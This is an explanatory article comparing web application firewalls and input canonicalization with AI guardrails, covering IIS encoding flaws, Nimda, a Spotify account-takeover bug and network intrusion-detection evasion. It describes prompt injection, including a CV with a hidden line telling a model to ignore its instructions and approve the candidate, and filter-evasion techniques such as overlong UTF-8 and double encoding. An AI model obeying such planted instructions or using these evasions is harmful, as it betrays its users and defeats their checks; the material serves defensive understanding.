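# Web application firewalls and input canonicalization as a precedent for AI guardrails

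## What are a web application firewall and an AI guardrail, and why are they compared?

A web application firewall (WAF) is a program that sits between a website and its visitors. It compares each request with rules or with a model of known attacks, and decides whether to let the request through to the site. An AI guardrail does similar work for a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. It is a separate component that checks what goes into the model, or what comes out, against a policy. Both act as gates, while another program, the interpreter, carries out the request. The interpreter may be a web server, a database or a language model.

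Web filters have existed for more than 25 years, and attackers have found ways past them throughout that time. Engineers now use that history to explain AI guardrails, and some vendors sell guardrails under the name "firewall". How far the comparison holds depends on how web filters and guardrails work, which is easiest to see by following one input through each.

### A web request, from browser to database

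When a visitor types "red shoes" into an online shop's search box, the browser sends the words to the shop's server in an HTTP request. HTTP is the protocol browsers and web servers use to exchange requests and responses. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) defines it as stateless, meaning that a server can interpret each request without remembering earlier ones. A request has a method (GET fetches something, POST submits something), an address, header fields with details such as the browser type, and sometimes a body that holds a form or a file. Here the address ends in `/search?q=red%20shoes&size=10`, and everything after the question mark is a list of named parameters.

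The `%20` is a space. Some characters have a special meaning in a web address, such as the slash, which separates the parts of a path, and the question mark, which starts the list of parameters. When one of them is only part of a name, the sender replaces it with a percent sign and the character's numeric code. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for addresses, covers this method, called percent-encoding. For example, http.dev's *Percent-encoding* describes a file whose name contains slashes. The sender writes each slash as `%2F` so that the server does not treat it as a boundary between folders. The same character can therefore arrive in two forms, and every program that handles the address needs a rule for when to decode it.

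The WAF receives the request first. It splits the request into fields, checks them against its rules and, if nothing matches, forwards the request to the web application, which is the shop's own program. The application needs a list of shoes from the shop's database, so it writes a command in SQL, the language that most such databases accept:

`SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = 'red shoes'`

The quotation marks show the database where the customer's words begin and end. A carelessly written application builds this command by pasting whatever the customer typed between the two marks. If a customer searches for "men's shoes", the database treats the apostrophe as the closing mark and tries to read the rest, `s shoes'`, as part of the command. This search only causes an error, but an attacker could put working SQL after the apostrophe, and the database would run it. This attack is called SQL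 injection. An injection attack is any attack in which text supplied as data is run as an instruction. In cross-site scripting, another common form, the attacker's text is a script that runs in the browser of the next person who opens the page.

A WAF tries to spot such text before it reaches the application. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLED*, a study of five widely used WAFs, break a rule into a field, an operator, a value and an action. Their example is this:

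```
if url_parameter "user_input" contains "DROP TABLE"
then block
```

In this rule, the field is the `user_input` parameter, the operator is `contains`, the value is `DROP TABLE` (an SQL command that deletes a table), and the action is to block. A rule may instead log the request or make the visitor solve a CAPTCHA. Cloudflare, which runs a large WAF service, documents the same pattern of field, operator and value in *Expressions*, part of the manual for its rule language. Such a rule matches text regardless of its purpose, so a database forum that applied it to posts would block a student asking how to undo a `DROP TABLE`.

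ModSecurity, an open-source WAF engine, can apply a "transformation" to an input before comparing it with a rule's pattern. The sample rule in *Making Rules*, a guide from the OWASP CRS project, converts a request's address to lower case and denies the request if the result equals `/index.php`. *Making Rules* describes transformations as optional but recommends them, because without them an attacker may get past a rule by changing a few capitals. Converting to lower case is a simple example of canonicalization, which means turning all equivalent ways of writing an input into one agreed form before judging it.

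Few site owners write all their own rules. Many start from the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free, open-source collection of attack-detection rules for ModSecurity and compatible WAFs from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). According to Akhavani and colleagues, most vendors' custom rule sets are based on CRS. OWASP says CRS covers attacks including SQL injection, cross-site scripting, and local file inclusion, in which an attacker gets an application to open a file on the server that it should not.

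Because CRS is generic by design, it can block harmless requests. The *CRS Documentation* promises a minimum of these false positives but tells users to expect some tuning for each site. A stricter setting blocks more attack patterns but also more harmless traffic. CRS also checks the pages that a site sends out, and the documentation warns that an attacker can post a comment whose text triggers one of these outgoing rules, causing the WAF to block the whole page for every reader. The maintainers still leave the outgoing rules on by default because they think information leaks do more damage.

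### A prompt, from chat window to model

The shop now adds a chatbot. The customer's message, called the prompt, still travels inside an HTTP request, usually in the body. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps describe how a Cloudflare product that sits in front of the model handles the prompt.

The firewall first has to find the prompt in the request, and each language model provider arranges its messages differently. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) explains that when the format is unfamiliar, the firewall examines the entire body. A customer's name in a neighbouring field can then set off the detector for personal data. This kind of AI guardrail has to parse requests as a WAF does, so it runs the same risk of parsing them differently from the program behind it.

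Next, the firewall passes the prompt to several detectors at once, including one for personal data and one for unsafe topics. The topic detector is Llama Guard 3, an open-source language model specialised for judging content. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe prompts, a category such as hate or self-harm from a list of 13. The firewall adds the result to the request as a new field. The shop's security team can then write an ordinary WAF rule that blocks the request if this field shows an unsafe topic.

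Each analysis gets two seconds. If time runs out, the firewall decides based on the detections that have finished. This keeps the chatbot quick, but a prompt may go through before the slowest detector finishes. If no rule blocks the prompt, the language model answers it.

Cloudflare's design is one of many. In *SoK* (2025), Wang, Ji and colleagues sorted several dozen guardrails from the research literature by the technique each one uses:

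- Rule-based guardrails look for keywords or patterns, as a classic WAF does. They are fast, and anyone can see why they fired, but an attack in a new form falls outside the patterns.
- Model-based guardrails use a small classifier or a statistical test. Some developers train a compact neural network on examples of safe and unsafe prompts. Others measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text looks to a language model, and reject prompts that look like gibberish. Classifiers cope better with unfamiliar attacks but need plenty of training data.
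- LLM-based guardrails put the question to another large language model (LLM), often called a judge. Llama Guard belongs here. A judge can weigh what a request is after and give reasons, at a much higher computing cost.

Wang and colleagues also classify guardrails by when they act. A check before generation keeps a bad prompt from reaching the model and saves the computation needed to answer it, but it has to infer from the request alone what the answer would contain. A check during generation looks for signs of trouble in the model's internal state. This requires access that customers of a closed commercial model do not have, and it makes the guardrail less clearly separate from the model. A check after generation can examine the actual answer. Chatbots usually display their answers word by word, so checking the finished text delays the display, while checking the text as it is generated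 may let the user see a few sensitive words before the guardrail cuts the answer off.

Wang and colleagues put the condition for a successful attack in symbols. For a guardrail that inspects a prompt P, to which the model gives the response R, the attacker's harmful goal G is met when

Assess(guardrail, P) = allow **and** JUDGE(R, G) = True.

JUDGE tests whether the response delivers what the attacker wanted. An attack succeeds only if the guardrail lets the prompt through and the model, despite its safety training, produces the harmful answer. Similarly, an SQL injection succeeds when the WAF forwards the request and the application then builds a command that the database runs as the attacker intended.

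| | Web request | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | WAF | AI guardrail |
| What the gate looks for | signs of known attacks | breaches of the operator's policy, planted instructions |
| Interpreter | web application, then database | language model, then any tools it can use |
| Second line of defence | careful construction of the SQL command | the model's own safety training |
| The attack succeeds when | the gate allows the request and the database runs the attacker's text | the gate allows the prompt and the model complies |

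A WAF and an AI guardrail both have to predict what a different program will do with an input. Both also exist because the program behind them has faults. A WAF adds little protection against SQL injection if the application's programmers built every command safely. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar point about AI in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, writing that nobody would need the firewall they propose if all applications were perfectly secure.

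### The two jobs of an AI guardrail

Operators use guardrails against two quite different things, which the right-hand column of the table and much of the writing on the subject do not distinguish.

One is prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in their CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model follows an instruction in it. The attacker is a third party who may never use the system, and the recruiter is the victim. A guardrail against this has to check every document, web page or tool result that enters the model's input, as well as the user's own message.

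The other job is to refuse requests that the operator's policy forbids. Radwan and Deschamps mention a financial company that wants its chatbot to discuss only finance. Other operators worry about violence or crime. Unlike an instruction hidden in data, these requests come from a user who is entitled to instruct the model, but the operator objects to what the user asks for. When a user words such a request to get around the safeguards, it is called a jailbreak.

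The gate would also need different information in each case. "Approve this CV for interview" is a legitimate instruction when the recruiter types it and an attack when it appears inside the CV, so the decision depends on where the text came from. The origin of an off-limits request is seldom in doubt, and the decision depends on its content and the operator's policy. For example, a shop may not want its chatbot to answer questions about a competitor's prices, while a market researcher's chatbot may handle them routinely.

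Cloudflare's product history reflects this split. The company first added a detector for unsafe topics and planned to add prompt injection detection in the following weeks. By March 2026 it offered separate detectors for prompt injection, personal data and sensitive topics, and let customers define their own forbidden topics. Wang and colleagues likewise treat prompt injection as a different kind of attack from jailbreaking, and test whether guardrails against one also help against the other.

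Writers use "prompt injection" in broader and narrower senses. Molteni's *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* applies it to any attempt to manipulate a model through specially crafted inputs, which includes much of what others call jailbreaks. Some cases are borderline, such as a user who types a fake operator instruction. In the narrower sense, a third party's text reaches the model as data and the model follows it as an instruction. David C says people commonly call this "indirect" prompt injection. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison with the web because it describes the attack that resembles SQL injection.

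### Who makes the comparison

FINOS, a foundation in which financial firms work on open-source software and shared standards, recommends filtering as one of the controls in its AI governance framework. In *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, it calls the WAF "a helpful analogy": a WAF checks incoming traffic for attack patterns and outgoing responses for malicious scripts, and an AI system also needs monitoring in both directions. FINOS uses the analogy to explain where to put the filters and does not claim that they will work as well as a WAF. It advises that blocklists, which forbid certain strings and allow everything else, are suited to catching email addresses and known malicious code but do poorly against subtle prompt injection, for which it suggests an LLM judge.

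Cloudflare means the comparison more literally. Molteni introduced Firewall for AI as "an advanced Web Application Firewall" for applications that use language models, deployed in the same place as the ordinary WAF and controlled from the same panel. In his design, the firewall scores each prompt from 1 to 99, where 1 is most likely to be an injection, and customers write WAF rules based on the score. One argument for this arrangement is that a suspicious prompt is stronger evidence of an attack when it comes from an address that has also been probing the site's login page, and a guardrail that sees only the prompt would miss that. Molteni acknowledges that a security team can control each of the few operations a bank's website accepts, such as showing a balance or making a transfer, whereas a chatbot accepts any sentence. Cloudflare also sells WAFs, and a new product is presumably easier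 to sell in a category customers already buy.

A similar interest stands behind the GAF paper. All seven of its authors work at NeuralTrust, a vendor of security products for AI; the eight outsiders on its title page are "expert endorsers". It proposes a single enforcement point that would coordinate the separate guardrails of an application as a WAF coordinates defences for a website, together with a five-star rating for such products. It reports no test of either. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues do list five differences from a WAF. On their account a WAF:

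- matches patterns and does not interpret language;
- judges every request in isolation, whereas a conversation builds up over many turns;
- expects short exchanges, not continuous streams of text;
- can only allow or block, while a chatbot's operator may want to black out one phone number and keep the rest of the answer;
- watches for abuse in clicks and forms, not in dialogue.

Two of these are overstated. ModSecurity's rule language includes variables tied to a session or a network address, so a WAF can have some memory, and the CAPTCHA that Akhavani and colleagues mention is neither a pass nor a block. The point about language is much stronger, and the paper's table of attacks supports it. The table sorts conventional web attacks and attacks on AI into five layers of defence. SQL injection and cross-site scripting share the "syntactic" layer with encoded and obfuscated prompts. The web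 attack column is empty in the "semantic" and "context" layers, which deal with the meaning of a prompt and of a whole conversation. By this mapping, web filtering offers a precedent for attacks that depend on how a text is written but not for those that depend on what it means.

David C of the NCSC calls the related comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection "dangerous" because a language model does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

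## How did double encoding and Unicode get past filters that looked for forbidden strings?

A web filter that searches requests for a forbidden string checks only the characters it is given. But a web server decodes the addresses it receives, sometimes in several steps, and a string that looks harmless before one step may be the forbidden string after it. Attackers used this against Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS), through two flaws that became public in October 2000 and May 2001. The Nimda worm exploited both in September 2001.

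In these cases the gate was a check inside the web server, and the interpreter was the part of the same server that opened the requested file. The two parts read the same request differently, even though one company had written both.

### The string that IIS looked for

A web server should hand out only the files in its own web folders. A visitor requests a file by its path, such as `/data/prices.html`, and operating systems accept two dots in a path as shorthand for "the folder above this one". An attacker can therefore use enough `../` steps to reach files elsewhere on the disk, which is called directory traversal. On a Windows server the steps can also be written `..\`, because Windows separates folders with a backslash.

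IIS checked paths for such climbs. *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000), a security warning from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a request that climbs three folders and asks for a file in `winnt`, where Windows kept its system files. IIS was designed to refuse this request, and it did so as long as the dots and slashes arrived in their ordinary form.

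### 2000: a slash written in two bytes

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and UTF-8 is a way of writing these numbers as bytes. It uses one byte for the basic English letters, digits and punctuation, and two to four bytes for everything else. Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, sets out a pattern for each length, in which x marks the places that hold the character's number in binary. The number of the slash is 47, or 101111 in binary:

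```
one byte    0xxxxxxx             00101111             = 2F
two bytes   110xxxxx 10xxxxxx    11000000 10101111    = C0 AF
```

The first line is the correct encoding. The second is an overlong encoding, which pads the number with zeros until it fills the two-byte pattern. UTF-8 forbids this because every character has exactly one valid encoding, but a careless decoder may not check. If it strips the marker bits from the front of each byte and joins the rest, it gets 47 again and produces a slash. In a web address, the overlong slash appears as `%c0%af`.

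IIS checked paths for `../` before decoding them, and its decoder was too permissive. During the check, the slash was still encoded as two odd bytes, so IIS found no `../` and approved the path. The decoder then turned the two bytes into a slash, and IIS followed the path out of the web folders.

An anonymous poster on a web forum had described a version of the trick, but other readers could not make it work. The pseudonymous researcher rain forest puppy (2000), in *IIS %c1%1c remote command execution*, found that it failed on a test server with American settings but worked on a dozen sites that used other character sets. The researcher then wrote a script that tried all 65,535 possible values of the two bytes. Two of them, the overlong slash and the overlong backslash, produced a listing of the server's folders. Both worked on IIS 4 and IIS 5. The search required only a test server and a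 program to send requests, without access to Microsoft's source code.

Microsoft had already released the fix in August 2000, when it patched a less serious fault that made IIS apply the wrong folder's permissions to certain files (Microsoft, 2000, bulletin MS00-057). In October, Microsoft announced that the same patch also closed the new hole, because it made IIS treat the malformed address as invalid (Microsoft, 2000, bulletin MS00-078). Customers who had installed the patch were already protected. The others had gone without it for two months, perhaps because the August bulletin described the original fault as exploitable only "under very restricted conditions".

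The October bulletin also told administrators to check whether someone had used the flaw by searching the server's log for a successful request containing `/../`. The attackers' URLs did not contain that string when they arrived, so the log must have held the decoded version. IIS therefore had the forbidden string, but only after the check had finished.

### 2001: one decoding too many

The second flaw had much the same effect but needed no illegal bytes. In double encoding, attackers encoded an input twice so that it still looked harmless after a filter decoded it once.

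A backslash has the percent-encoding `%5c`. The percent sign is a character too, with the code 25, so it can also appear in encoded form, as `%25`. If a sender encodes the percent sign in `%5c`, the result is `%255c`. NSFOCUS's *Microsoft IIS CGI Filename Decode Error Vulnerability* (2001), the advisory from the security company that found the flaw, follows the string through the server:

| Step | String | What happens |
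|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | `..%255c` | IIS decodes it once, turning `%25` into `%` |
| IIS checks the path | `..%5c` | The check finds no `..\` and approves |
| IIS decodes again | `..\` | IIS climbs to the folder above |

When a visitor runs a program on the server, the request carries the program's name and some parameters. IIS was supposed to decode only the parameters at the last step, but by mistake it decoded the name as well.

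NSFOCUS also pointed out that an attacker could encode the `5` and the `c`, separately or together, which gives several doubly encoded spellings of one backslash. Adding `%255c` to the list of forbidden strings would have blocked only one of them. Microsoft's patch, in bulletin MS01-026, instead moved the security checks so that they ran "only after all translation steps are complete" (Microsoft, 2001). By then the path contained a plain `..\`, whichever spelling the attacker had used.

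### Limiting the damage when the check fails

Both flaws let a stranger run programs on the server, but with limited rights. IIS handled anonymous visitors through a special Windows account, which was still subject to Windows file permissions. Microsoft's October 2000 bulletin stressed that the flaw did not bypass them. But the default permissions were broad. The account belonged to the Everyone group, which could run most operating system commands, so on a server with default settings an intruder could delete files, upload programs or reformat the disk.

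CERT/CC advised administrators who could not install the patch to set file permissions so that IIS could open nothing outside the web folders. This works against both flaws, and would work against others of the same type. Windows checks permissions when a program opens a file, after all the decoding is finished, so it makes no difference how the attacker encoded the path.

CERT/CC also suggested keeping the web folders on a separate disk volume, since a path made of `../` steps cannot cross from one volume to another. Microsoft thought that this left customers at "significantly less risk", but CERT/CC warned that the measure gave "only very limited protection" and that an intruder could get around it, though it did not explain how. One weakness was that files on the same drive as the web folders remained within reach, so Microsoft advised administrators to remove sample applications and other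 misusable files from those folders.

### What Nimda did with the two flaws

Nimda appeared on 18 September 2001. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) lists several ways it spread, including email, shared network folders and visits to infected websites. Infected computers also scanned the internet for IIS servers and tried to break into them through the traversal flaws or through back doors that earlier worms had left. Once on a server, Nimda added JavaScript to the web pages there so that visitors' browsers would download the worm.

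A later revision of the advisory (CERT/CC, 2001) reproduces the 16 lines that Nimda left in the log of any web server it probed. Four are attempts to find the back door left by the Code Red II worm, and the other 12 are attempts at directory traversal. Those 12 contain seven different spellings of a slash or backslash, some overlong and some left over from double encoding. Nimda worked through the whole list and needed only one attempt to succeed, so it could break into a server without first identifying its flaw.

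By then, the patch for overlong slashes was 13 months old and the one for double encoding was four months old, so Nimda's success on IIS servers is evidence of slow patching as well as bad checks. It also suggests the difficulty a filter built from known spellings would have faced, since an attacker can generate variants automatically more easily than a defender can collect them.

### Why the check has to come last

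Both patches follow the rule that a check must come after the last transformation of the input. Any later change, including decoding and changes that programmers make for safety, may create the string that the check was meant to catch. For example, if a program deletes "cat" from "cacatt" in a single pass, the remaining letters form "cat" again. A filter that deletes `../` in a single pass has the same weakness, so it would have to check the result again.

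Inside one program, the rule is simple to state but can be hard to follow. In October 2000, members of the Unicode Technical Committee, which maintains the standard, argued by email about what the IIS flaw meant for them. Hart (2000) collected the messages in *Security concerns with UTF-8*, including one from Cris Bailiff, whose job was reviewing other people's web code. Bailiff complained that he had often argued himself "blue in the face" that deleting `../` from file names was not enough. He also asked which part of a system did the conversion from UTF-8. It could be the web server, the application's programming language, a standard library or the operating system. A programmer who does not know which of them converts the text last does not know where to put the check.

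Mark Davis, another participant, illustrated the problem with an example of three programs. The first filters the raw bytes, the second converts them from UTF-8 into another character set, and the third acts on the converted text, relying on the filter to have removed anything dangerous. Davis said the third program could do its own filtering, the converter could reject overlong forms, or the filter could decode UTF-8. He thought fixing the converter would be easiest in many real situations.

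A WAF can never fully follow the rule, because it is a separate program and the application behind it will always decode the request again. The best it can do is decode the request the same way first and check the result. ModSecurity's transformations do this, but they work only if the firewall decodes exactly as the application will.

### How the Unicode standard closed the gap

Davis's second repair required a decision by the committee. The Unicode Consortium's *Corrigendum #1* (2000) explains that version 3.0 of the standard prohibited software from producing overlong forms but allowed it to interpret them, as the IIS decoder had done.

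Hart noted that the designers of Unicode had taught programmers to be lenient with input they did not recognise, so that old software would keep working when new characters were added, while security engineers preferred to refuse anything outside the specification. Ken Whistler, who was not yet convinced that UTF-8 had a security problem, wanted the standard to recommend checking for overlong forms but not require it. He worried that under a strict rule even a basic copying function would have to inspect every character to comply, although he conceded that this example was open to criticism. Doug Ewell, who had written code to detect overlong forms, replied that such code was simple and fast and that there was nothing to gain from accepting them.

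There was already a case for strictness in 1998, when an earlier edition of the UTF-8 specification warned that an attacker might exploit "an incautious UTF-8 parser." Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) quotes the passage in its guidance for programmers. Bailiff wrote that the developers of every decoder he had tested, commercial or free, had failed to heed the warning.

The standards settled on strict decoding. The corrigendum, which took effect on 9 November 2000, three weeks after Microsoft's bulletin, barred software from accepting overlong forms. RFC 3629, Yergeau's 2003 specification, turned the old warning into a requirement that decoders "MUST protect against decoding invalid sequences". It also bans the bytes C0 and C1, because a two-byte sequence starting with either can only hold a number small enough for one byte. The byte after E0 must be at least A0, which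 rules out three-byte forms of characters that fit into two bytes. A similar limit after F0 rules out overlong four-byte forms. A decoder can apply these limits as the bytes arrive, before it has worked out which character they encode.

To justify the requirement, Yergeau cited an overlong encoding of the dot that disguised `/../`, and wrote that a "widespread virus" had used this exploit against web servers in 2001. He did not name the virus, but the date and target fit Nimda.

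Old decoders that accepted overlong forms remained in use for years. According to the blog post *Occam's Razor, as applied to UTF-8* (2006), Microsoft had built much of its UTF-8 support under the lenient rule, and its Internet Explorer team had only recently dealt with the issue. The handbook chapter *Unicode issues* reports the same fault in libxml2, a widely used XML library, until January 2008. A filter that relies on the programs behind it to reject overlong forms therefore depends on all of them being up to date.

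### Three conditions for a canonical form

Rejecting overlong forms does not help in the many cases where several spellings are all legitimate. In an example from Microsoft's August 2000 bulletin, `c:\dir\test.dat`, `test.dat` and `..\..\test.dat` may all name the same file on one computer. Canonicalization maps them to a single name, such as the first, so a filter can make one decision about the file instead of three.

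Canonicalization must meet three conditions to be useful to a gate. Here, c(x) is the canonical form of an input x, and I(x) is what the interpreter does with x. Two inputs x and y are equivalent when the interpreter treats them alike, or I(x) = I(y).

- Uniqueness: equivalent inputs get the same form. If I(x) = I(y), then c(x) = c(y).
- Stability: applying canonicalization twice changes nothing. c(c(x)) = c(x).
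- Fidelity: the interpreter treats the original and the canonical form alike. I(c(x)) = I(x).

Each condition prevents a different failure. IIS lacked uniqueness in 2000 because it checked different text for an ordinary slash and an overlong one but opened the same file. The minor fault that Microsoft patched in August 2000 was a failure of fidelity. For certain malformed addresses, the canonicalization routine found the right file but treated it as being in the wrong folder, so IIS looked up that folder's permissions.

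Double encoding is possible because decoding a percent-encoded string twice can give a different result from decoding it once. One pass turns `%255c` into `%5c`, and a second turns that into a backslash. A gate that keeps decoding until nothing changes will find the backslash, but it may also block harmless requests. If a programmer searches a help forum for the text `%5c`, the browser correctly sends `%255c`, and the forum decodes it once to recover `%5c`. The gate decodes it twice, gets a backslash that the forum never produces, and may block the search. A gate can avoid decoding too few or too many times only if its designers know how many times the interpreter decodes.

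Stability follows from the other two conditions. By fidelity, the interpreter treats c(x) and x alike, so by uniqueness they must have the same canonical form, which means that c(c(x)) = c(x). Stability is still worth listing separately because it is easy to test. A programmer only has to run the function twice and compare the results, whereas testing uniqueness or fidelity requires knowing what the interpreter does with every input. Any difference between the two results proves that uniqueness or fidelity has failed.

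### Unicode's own canonical forms

Even valid Unicode text may spell the same thing in several ways. Yergeau's example is the letter é, which can be written as a single character (U+00E9) or as a plain e (U+0065) followed by a combining accent (U+0301) that attaches to it. The two look the same to a reader but consist of different bytes, so a filter that compares text byte by byte would not match a name on its blocklist to the same name in the other spelling.

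Unicode's remedy is canonicalization, which it calls normalization. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2025) explains that if programs keep text in a normalized form, equivalent strings have a unique binary representation. Of the four forms, NFC and NFKC matter most here. NFC takes combined characters apart and then puts them together again in a fixed way, so both spellings of é become U+00E9. NFKC does the same and also replaces characters that Unicode regards as variants of a more basic one. For instance, NFC leaves the small raised letter ᴮ (U+1D2E) unchanged, while NFKC turns it into an ordinary B.

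*Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025), a study of how computers count the words in a text, describes the two kinds of equivalence behind these forms. NFC merges only canonically equivalent characters, which should always look and behave the same. NFKC also merges compatibility equivalents, which share an abstract meaning but may look or behave differently.

Whether either normalization form suits a gate depends on the interpreter. Some file systems treat the two spellings of é as one file name, and others keep two separate files. NFKC causes larger changes. It turns 2⁵ into 25, which may not matter in a username but is wrong in a mathematics forum. It also turns the wide slash ／, which Unicode provides to go with Chinese and Japanese characters, into an ordinary one. A program that checks a path before applying NFKC therefore has the same flaw that IIS had in 2000, except that the wide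 slash is a valid character.

Neither form handles characters that merely look alike. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а are different letters, and normalization rightly keeps them apart, because Russian text needs the Cyrillic one. An older edition of the Unicode Consortium's security report describes a fraudulent message whose link imitated PayPal's address with a capital I in place of a lower-case l. That fraud used only English letters, and Unicode, which had more than 107,000 characters at the time, offered many more look-alikes. To catch them, a gate needs a separate table of look-alikes, and its designers have to decide which resemblances count.

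### How an unstable form gave away Spotify accounts

The music service Spotify allowed usernames in any script, and even a snowman symbol. In 2013 its engineers described an incident from some years earlier, in which a user claimed on the company's support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum manager challenged him to prove it, and within minutes the manager's account had a new playlist and a new password.

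Spotify stored each username as the user had typed it and in a canonical form used for comparisons, so that nobody could register "BigBird" if "bigbird" already existed. It computed the canonical form with a function from Twisted, an open-source programming library. The function followed a specification written for a chat protocol, under which a second pass should not have changed the result. This held for most names, but for a name in small raised capitals, such as ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, the first pass gave BIGBIRD and the second gave bigbird.

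An attacker who wanted bigbird's account therefore registered ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ. Spotify applied the function once, got BIGBIRD, found that nobody had that name, and created the account. The attacker then requested a password reset for the new account. Spotify again applied the function once and sent a reset link to BIGBIRD's email address, which was the attacker's. When the attacker followed the link, Spotify applied the function to BIGBIRD, got bigbird, and changed the victim's password. Spotify had correctly checked who owned BIGBIRD, but it then applied the function a second time, which changed the account being reset.

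The engineers found that the specification covered only the characters in Unicode 3.2, while the raised capitals came from a later version. Twisted had originally refused such characters, but only because a Python module raised an error for them. An upgrade from Python 2.4 to 2.5 removed the error, and Twisted then processed the characters incorrectly without any warning. Neither Spotify's code nor Twisted's had changed. The function was stable on the text its authors designed it for, but failed on other text.

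Spotify first closed registration, then reopened it a few hours later for names that the canonicalization function left unchanged. The permanent fix runs the function twice and rejects any name if the two results differ, so Spotify did not need to know which characters caused the problem. The few stolen accounts were easy to identify because each attacker's account had an incorrect canonical name.

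The same test would stop double encoding if a gate refused every request that a second round of decoding would change. The forum user who searches for `%5c` would then get an error message. Spotify could refuse usernames this way because people can pick another name, but someone who wants to discuss a particular piece of text has no substitute for it.

### What canonicalization does to legitimate text

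Removing characters does the most damage when a reader cannot see them but the text needs them. The best known such character is the zero-width joiner, which has no width or shape of its own and makes the computer display its neighbours as one sign. Di Cristofaro gives the example of the emoji for a face with spiral eyes, which consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner, and the symbol for dizziness. If a program removes the joiner, the reader sees a face followed by a separate symbol. An emoji of two women kissing consists of eight characters, three of them joiners. In Persian, correct spelling requires a related character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep certain letters within a word from connecting. Several Indian scripts use both characters to control how letters combine.

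An invisible Unicode joiner in the middle of a forbidden word stops a simple text search from matching, while a reader still sees the word. Neither NFC nor NFKC normalization removes joiners, so a filter has to delete them in a separate step. If the filter passes on the shortened text, it damages Persian spelling and breaks emoji apart. If it checks a shortened copy and passes on the original, the text survives, but the interpreter receives something slightly different from what the filter approved.

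Spotify handled a similar conflict by displaying the name as the user typed it and using the canonical version only for comparison. Because it had customers all over the world, it also refused to restrict usernames to unaccented English letters, even though that would have avoided the problem. A filter can also accept joiners only where a script or a known emoji requires them. That preserves most legitimate text, but someone has to write rules for each script and update them whenever Unicode adds emoji.

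## Why do a filter and the program behind it read the same request differently?

A filter and the program behind it each need a parser, the code that divides incoming bytes into parts such as headers, fields and values. Different people usually write the two parsers for different purposes, so the parsers sometimes produce different results from the same request. This is called a parser differential. Two researchers at the security company Secure Networks described the problem in 1998 while studying products that watched networks for break-ins, and WAFs have the same weakness.

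### A monitor that has to guess

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examined network intrusion detection systems (IDSs). An IDS sits beside a network, copies the packets (small units of data) that pass by, and searches them for signs of an attack. For example, attackers at the time were exploiting a web program called phf, so an IDS might look for the letters `phf` in requests to web servers.

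Finding three letters is easy once the IDS has the whole request. But a request may arrive in several packets, in any order, and the server uses the number on each packet to put them back together. The IDS has to reassemble them with the same result. According to Ptacek and Newsham, it is trying to predict another machine's behaviour from the packets sent to it. Even an IDS without bugs can get this wrong. For example, a server that runs out of memory discards incoming packets, and the IDS cannot see from the packets that this has happened.

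Attackers can exploit a wrong prediction in two ways. In an insertion attack, the IDS accepts a packet that the server rejects. The attacker adds packets that only the IDS will accept to a request for `phf`, so the IDS reads something like `photograph-file`. In an evasion attack, the server accepts a packet that the IDS rejects, so the IDS misses part of the request. In Ptacek and Newsham's example, the IDS reads a request for `/cgi-bin/phf` as `/gin/f`.

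An IDS is vulnerable to insertion if it is more lenient than the server, and to evasion if it is stricter. It therefore has to be exactly as strict as the server, and it usually monitors many servers at once.

To find their attacks, Ptacek and Newsham read the source code of the 4.4BSD operating system and noted the conditions under which it discards a packet. If an intrusion detection system does not apply one of these conditions, an attacker may be able to exploit the difference. In FreeBSD 2.2, a descendant of 4.4BSD, they listed 11 places where the main routine for incoming packets discards a packet, and 12 more in the code for optional features.

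Many of the mismatches were ordinary bugs. Some IDSs did not verify a packet's checksum, a number used to detect damaged data, and their makers could fix this by adding the check. Other mismatches could not be fixed this way because servers handled the same packets differently. A router may split a packet into fragments if it is too large for part of the network. An attacker can send two fragments that cover the same part of the packet but contain different data. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux, 4.4BSD and two other systems let later data replace earlier data in some cases. Without information about which system the server runs, an IDS cannot determine which data the server kept.

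Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular intrusion detection systems (IDSs), and all four were vulnerable to every attack they tried. They also pointed out that an IDS is fail-open, meaning that traffic continues without protection when the IDS breaks down. In their view, good firewalls are fail-closed and block everything if they crash.

### Rewriting the traffic so that there is nothing to guess

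Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, traced the ambiguities to three sources:

- The IDS may not implement the whole protocol. None of the four products in the 1998 tests reassembled fragments correctly.
- The IDS may not know how the server treats unusual input, such as overlapping fragments. Internet standards often leave these cases open.
- The IDS may not know the network between itself and the server, so it cannot tell whether a packet will get there. Each packet carries a time-to-live (TTL) number, which every router on the way reduces by one. A router discards the packet when the number reaches zero. An attacker can set the TTL just high enough to reach the IDS but too low to reach the server.

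Careful programming can remove only the first source, because the traffic does not contain the facts needed to settle the other two. The attacker can often discover those facts by sending test packets to the server and watching how it responds.

Handley and colleagues illustrated this with an attacker who wants to send the word "root", the name of the administrator's account on Unix systems. The attacker sends each of the four letters twice, once from "root" and once from the harmless word "nice", and both copies claim the same place in the stream:

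```
place        1   2   3   4
attack       r   o   o   t
decoy        n   i   c   e
```

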